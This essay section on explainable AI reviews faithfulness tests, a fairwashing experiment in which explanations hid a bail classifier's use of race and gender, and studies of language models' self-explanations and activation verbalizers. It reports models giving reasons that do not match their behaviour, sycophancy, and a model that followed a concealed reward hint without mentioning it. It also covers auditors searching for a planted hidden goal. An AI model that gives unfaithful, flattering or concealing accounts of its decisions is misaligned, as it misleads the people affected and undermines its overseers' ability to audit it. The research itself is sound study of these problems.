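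Another weakness of the faithfulness score is that it compares answers, not reasons. One classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm. CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white", while the basic version mentioned the sky and clouds but left out the answer. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that CAuSE may have exposed a shortcut, which is possible, but agreement on "yes" does not show that the lack of colour affected the classifier's answer. Running the classifier on a colour version of the picture would be a better test.

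Two annotators also rated 150 explanations of Qwen-VL's answers on a five-point scale. For the picture questions, they rated CAuSE higher than the basic version on how well the explanation justified the classifier's answer (2.53 against 1.90), even though CAuSE shared fewer words with the references. They rated its fluency lower (2.55 against 3.05). The version with lower measured plausibility was therefore better in one way that matters to readers, though both versions got modest ratings.

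### Explanations that hide unfair decisions

Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness protects readers only if the test used to measure it can detect false reasons. In the bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, the test could not. Their altered version of MUSE favored explanations that cited the features users wanted to see and matched the classifier's outputs.

All 47 law students in the study were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They objected most to the classifier considering race and gender, and most wanted it to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

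| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier's outputs | Students who trusted the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's actual rules, which used race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

There were only about ten students in each group, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The difference between the explanations with and without race and gender is far too large to be chance. The students showed this difference even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their comments confirmed that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

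The explanation that students trusted most had only 0.7 percentage points lower fidelity than the one that included race and gender, so both would have met any reasonable minimum. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still mislead. In their proof, the model uses a forbidden feature and the explanation cites a permitted one that always has the same value, so no case in the data can reveal the difference. More generally, such explanations are possible when the forbidden features can be reconstructed from the permitted ones.

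The false loan letter could pass a fidelity test in the same way if nearly all the bank's customers in the penalised postcodes also had low incomes. To show that the letter is false, someone would have to change the postcode on an application without changing the income.

Some researchers call this use of explanations "fairwashing", and *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) lists it among the main criticisms of current methods. Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, but a developer could get a similar result by accident. Adjusting an explanation method until users like the reasons, while checking only that the outputs still match, optimises for much the same thing.

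### Simplified explanations as idealisations

A surrogate model differs from the model it explains, even when it isn't designed to mislead. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses what he calls the rationalization objection to methods like LIME. LIME's weighted sum works quite differently from a neural network and sometimes gives a different answer, so critics conclude that such methods can offer only rationalizations, much as a person might invent a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds.

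Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. Deliberate distortions in such models are called idealisations. The ideal gas law, for example, treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact. He argues that if false models can give real understanding of gases, a weighted sum can give real understanding of a neural network without matching it perfectly or computing its output in the same way.

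This answers the claim that an explanation is worthless just because it is partly false, but it does not show which false explanations are acceptable. For that, Sullivan uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. For example, at low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles hardly affect the relation between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, so ignoring them makes it easier to see what does affect it.

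Her contrasting example is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The institute later dropped this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

By this standard, leaving out the applicant's years in their job (+0.05) resembles the gas law, whereas leaving out the postcode (−0.40) resembles the nitrogen model. Whether a simplification is good also depends on its purpose. The London Underground map distorts the tunnels' layout, which is harmless for someone changing trains but not for someone planning to dig. Likewise, a list of income and debt may be a good simplification for an applicant planning to reapply but a bad one for an auditor.

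The comparison with physics is weakest on how we know what can be ignored. Physicists can add the particle interactions back into their equations and confirm that, under the right conditions, they barely change the result. They also know that the law fails at high pressure and have other equations for that case. Users of an AI explanation rarely have either kind of knowledge. The nearest equivalent is to change the omitted features and check that the output stays almost the same, as some tests of faithfulness do.

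Sullivan concludes that leading feature-attribution and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations, and suggests ways to improve them. Simplified explanations can therefore be defended as idealisations in principle, but the defence has to be justified for each method.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

According to Sullivan, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already proposed a way to avoid the problem in 2019. She argued that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", and that for high-stakes decisions people should instead use models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees, so that the model itself serves as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly say that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, but they conclude that explanations should be faithful near the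 input.

How much this would reduce accuracy depends on the task. Fleisher reports Rudin's argument that simple models are about as accurate as neural networks for many uses, and agrees that where this is so, there is strong reason to prefer them. But he also notes that many developers think neural networks are much better at tasks such as translation and image recognition. It would be reasonable to ask a bank that uses a few dozen facts about each applicant to show that a readable model would do worse, but the same demand would make little sense for a system that reads brain scans.

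The bail experiment illustrates the benefit. Lakkaraju and Bastani built the classifier as a readable set of rules to learn what students would think of it if they understood it. It was right about 83% of the time. Students who saw the rules could see that the classifier used race, and almost all of them rejected it. But the experiment did not include a more complex classifier, so it does not show whether readability reduced accuracy.

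Using a readable model also doesn't settle what to tell a particular reader. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a weighted sum with hundreds of important features, even though every weight is visible. If the bank replaced its model with a simple sum of the five loan contributions, the postcode's −0.40 would no longer be in doubt, and an auditor could check it in seconds. But the bank could still send the applicant any of the three letters.

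## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a language model, which reads each application, makes the decision and writes the letter to the applicant. The letter is a self-explanation, and most applicants would find it easier to read than a list of SHAP scores. But it is harder to tell whether the letter gives the real reasons for a refusal, because there are no separate scores to check it against.

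### Why self-explanations suit their readers

A self-explanation tends to have all three user-facing properties without any special design. Applicants can ask for simpler terms or more detail, which makes the explanation more relevant to them, and their follow-up questions give them some control over it. The reasons the model gives also tend to agree with prior knowledge, because it learned to write from text in which people often explain their decisions.

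Further training strengthens these tendencies. Developers train language models to give coherent, helpful answers, and Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2024 that this can also make the models' explanations more convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who cite that work, also point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them. If an applicant suggests that income mattered more than the postcode and an auditor suggests the reverse, a sycophantic model might agree with both, although at most one can be right.

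Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat an argument by the researcher Advait Sarkar that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about how that process worked. It could therefore give a good explanation for refusing a loan from general knowledge of why banks refuse loans, much as an outsider would. Nothing guarantees that the model has access to what drove its decision, but some information about the decision could still carry over into the explanation. Asking a model to justify its decision can also change the decision.

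People can also give fluent but wrong explanations of their own choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then gave their reasons. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the faces, and many participants explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The experimenters could tell that these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choices. A later experiment suggests that people base such reports partly on internal evidence of their decision and partly on the misleading feedback. Language models' explanations of themselves might likewise be based partly on internal evidence.

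### Reasoning, summaries and later explanations

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, can influence the answer because the model uses the words it has already written to produce the next ones. But the answer may not depend on it. Šekrst and Geld report that when Lanham and colleagues in 2023 cut reasoning short or inserted errors into it, the answer often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues showed the same year that a misleading hint in the prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

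According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. Summarising can introduce further errors. Like a paragraph that a language model writes from SHAP scores, a summary can also match its source and still be wrong about the model.

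A model can also write an explanation after it has answered, for example when a user asks "Why?" This explanation cannot have influenced the answer. It may still be accurate, but the way the model produces it does not ensure this.

Hints like those Turpin and colleagues used became a standard way to test whether reasoning is faithful. The test works only if the hint sways the model, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this happens less often as models improve. A newer model may therefore do better on the test because it ignores hints, even if its reasoning is no more faithful. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

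### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Mayne and colleagues instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a language model classifies a patient as probably having heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. An observer sees the patient's description, the model's answer, and the description of a second patient who is younger but otherwise the same. The observer then predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Since the explanation is about the first patient, it cannot simply reveal the answer for the second.

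The measure, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

*NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they provide 9 of the 30 percentage points of possible improvement, so NSG is 30%. A negative value means the explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate.

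Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, which covered topics such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. They mostly paired real cases that differed in at most two features, so that the second question would still make sense. Earlier tests had often changed questions artificially, for example by inserting random words. The observers were five other language models.

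On average, explanations from each of the 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The benefit varied by topic, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not help or made predictions worse.

These gains do not prove that the models have access to their own reasons, because a sensible guess might help an observer just as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

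| Family of explained model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning trace, which was not available to the other model. But the Gemma 3 models produce no reasoning trace, and their own explanations still did better by 1.7 percentage points.

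The last column, which I have calculated from their figures, puts this advantage in proportion.

The outside model supplied about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that another capable model would also have given. Those reasons can be faithful even if they are guesses, but such guesses are least likely to be right when the explained model has an unusual reason for its answer.

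Some explanations misled every observer. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. If it had followed its stated principle, it would have continued straight again, so the principle cannot fully account for the first choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. For ten of the models, Mayne and colleagues report that between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were misleading in this way, with the highest rates among the smallest models.

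Most of the wider results do not suggest that the models hide social biases, although the dilemma might. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who always predicted the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. Its explanations achieved 35.6%, so they could still have conveyed much more.

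A high NSG would also leave some doubt about the model's reasons, because an explanation could cite the wrong one of two correlated features. The models in these tests had no obvious incentive to conceal anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that had one.

### An experiment on false trust

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who cannot easily check an answer themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each participant saw eight problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment.

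One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments from the problem and the answer alone. Most of these texts therefore imitate self-explanations, since R1 wrote only the trace.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

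*false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted*

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
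| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not support this well, because false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to groups at random, so knowledge should have been just as limited in the other groups.

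The traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not increase acceptance of wrong answers. Overall, people who saw the traces judged answers as accurately as people who saw arguments for and against. On problems participants said they could not solve, the group with traces had the lowest false trust of the five groups, at 43.9%.

The results for one-sided arguments fit the conclusion better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

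Seeing arguments for and against an answer did reduce acceptance of wrong answers, to 46.9%, but the evidence for this benefit is also weak. Palod and colleagues' main analysis compared each of the other groups with the group that saw both sides. The group that saw only answers made significantly fewer correct judgments, and the group that saw one-sided arguments accepted significantly more wrong answers. Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for the 15 comparisons in the analysis.

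The best format may also depend on how often the model is wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, those who saw traces would have judged correctly 72% of the time, compared with 66% for those who saw arguments for and against.

A more robust result is that participants said 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces had. The arguments, which got the best ratings, were written by a different model that had never seen R1's reasoning. The traces got the worst ratings, although they were the only texts that could have influenced the answer.

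Wrong answers can also come with explanations that are designed to persuade. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that more than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in such explanations as in ordinary explanations of right answers.

### Whether people can act on a self-explanation

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. One reason is that the usual tests of faithfulness depend on assumptions that often don't hold for language models. Another is that a faithful explanation may be too technical to use, as the bank's scoring formula would be for most applicants.

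They concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and call actionability a complement to faithfulness rather than a substitute. For example, if the loan letter gives the applicant's income as the reason for refusal when the postcode was decisive, the applicant might spend a year earning more and be refused again.

Their conclusion is stronger than this concession supports. They say that self-explanations are not literal accounts of a model's reasoning, and recommend moving beyond plausibility and faithfulness as the main objectives. Whether that is reasonable depends on how people use the explanations.

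Herrewijnen and colleagues propose, for example, that a language model give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The text needs to be true about the patient, which the doctor can check against scans and test results. Its faithfulness hardly matters, because it does not need to describe how the model works. They also suggest having several models argue for different views, so that people consider a wider range of points before deciding.

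One proposed use of self-explanations is to help people audit, debug and contest automated decisions. This requires the model's actual reasons, and a good argument for refusing a loan would not by itself show why the model refused it.

Some evidence suggests that text can improve decisions without describing the model's reasons. In Łajewska and Balog's *Trust Me on This* (2026), 21 online workers compared pairs of generated answers to questions and said which they trusted more. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 after seeing accurate notes about the answers' sources or omissions. The notes described the evidence behind the answers, and readers could use them without knowing anything about the model's computation. Some participants still preferred a worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

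Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring actionability with experiments on people's decisions, but they have not run any. Such experiments could show whether a text is useful as an argument, but not that it is safe to use as an account of the model, because even false highlights can improve decisions if they happen to indicate when the model is right.

### Putting a model's internal activity into words

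Another approach is to generate text from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for its reasons. As a language model processes text, it represents its state at each point as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a model to work as a pair. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

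*fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)*

Both errors are average squared differences. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. The objective does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalise it for drifting from that style.

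Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two advantages in using the verbalizer rather than asking the model a follow-up question. First, a model that answers a question can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, whereas the verbalizer receives only one activation. Second, a follow-up question relies on the model to answer honestly. They suggest, more speculatively, that the verbalizer might report accurately even when the model would not.

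In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the prompt that indicated a reward for even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbalizer's text did. The researchers then edited that text to say that even numbers would be penalised, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This made the model give odd numbers much more often.

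Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as turning Claude's thoughts into text and counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

Suppose the text contains the claims that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. Replacing the second claim with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness whose description helps the police find a suspect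 but does not establish what the suspect did.

They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the analysis had been wrong about the feature's role, the replacement would probably not have had the predicted effect.

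Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly support the objection. Deleting true claims from the texts harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score depends somewhat on truth. But deleting false claims related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that a claim can improve the score just by being close to the truth. The researchers ran these tests only on claims about the text the model was reading, not on claims about the model's own reasoning, which are harder to check.

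False claims are common, and longer training does not reliably remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour. The two studies used different models, which may explain the difference. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy during a short final stage of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague.

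Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the texts as sources of hypotheses and check them by other means as well as by reconstruction, as they did by editing the text about rewards. Šekrst and Geld accept that this edit shows the activation influenced the model's choice, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards, since it could instead represent the instructions in the prompt. The distinction matters little for predicting the model's next number, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model intended to deceive.

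Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using such a text as an explanation. There must be an independent check that could prove it wrong. The words that identify an activation should appear separately from claims about what it does, so that readers know which part the reconstruction score supports. The checks should be stricter where mistakes would do more harm. They note that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, which are among the main things auditors hope to detect. In Anthropic's test, however, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the hidden goal. Auditors using the method found that goal in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the method.

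Bazzani and Mossing tested whether these texts can reveal why a model made a mistake. They showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed that question's mark and ran the model again to see whether the mark had caused the error. They then had another language model predict the cause from the verbalizer's text. Performance on this task stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, although reconstruction kept improving.

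One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several methods based on activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Running the model on the changed prompt tests this more directly.
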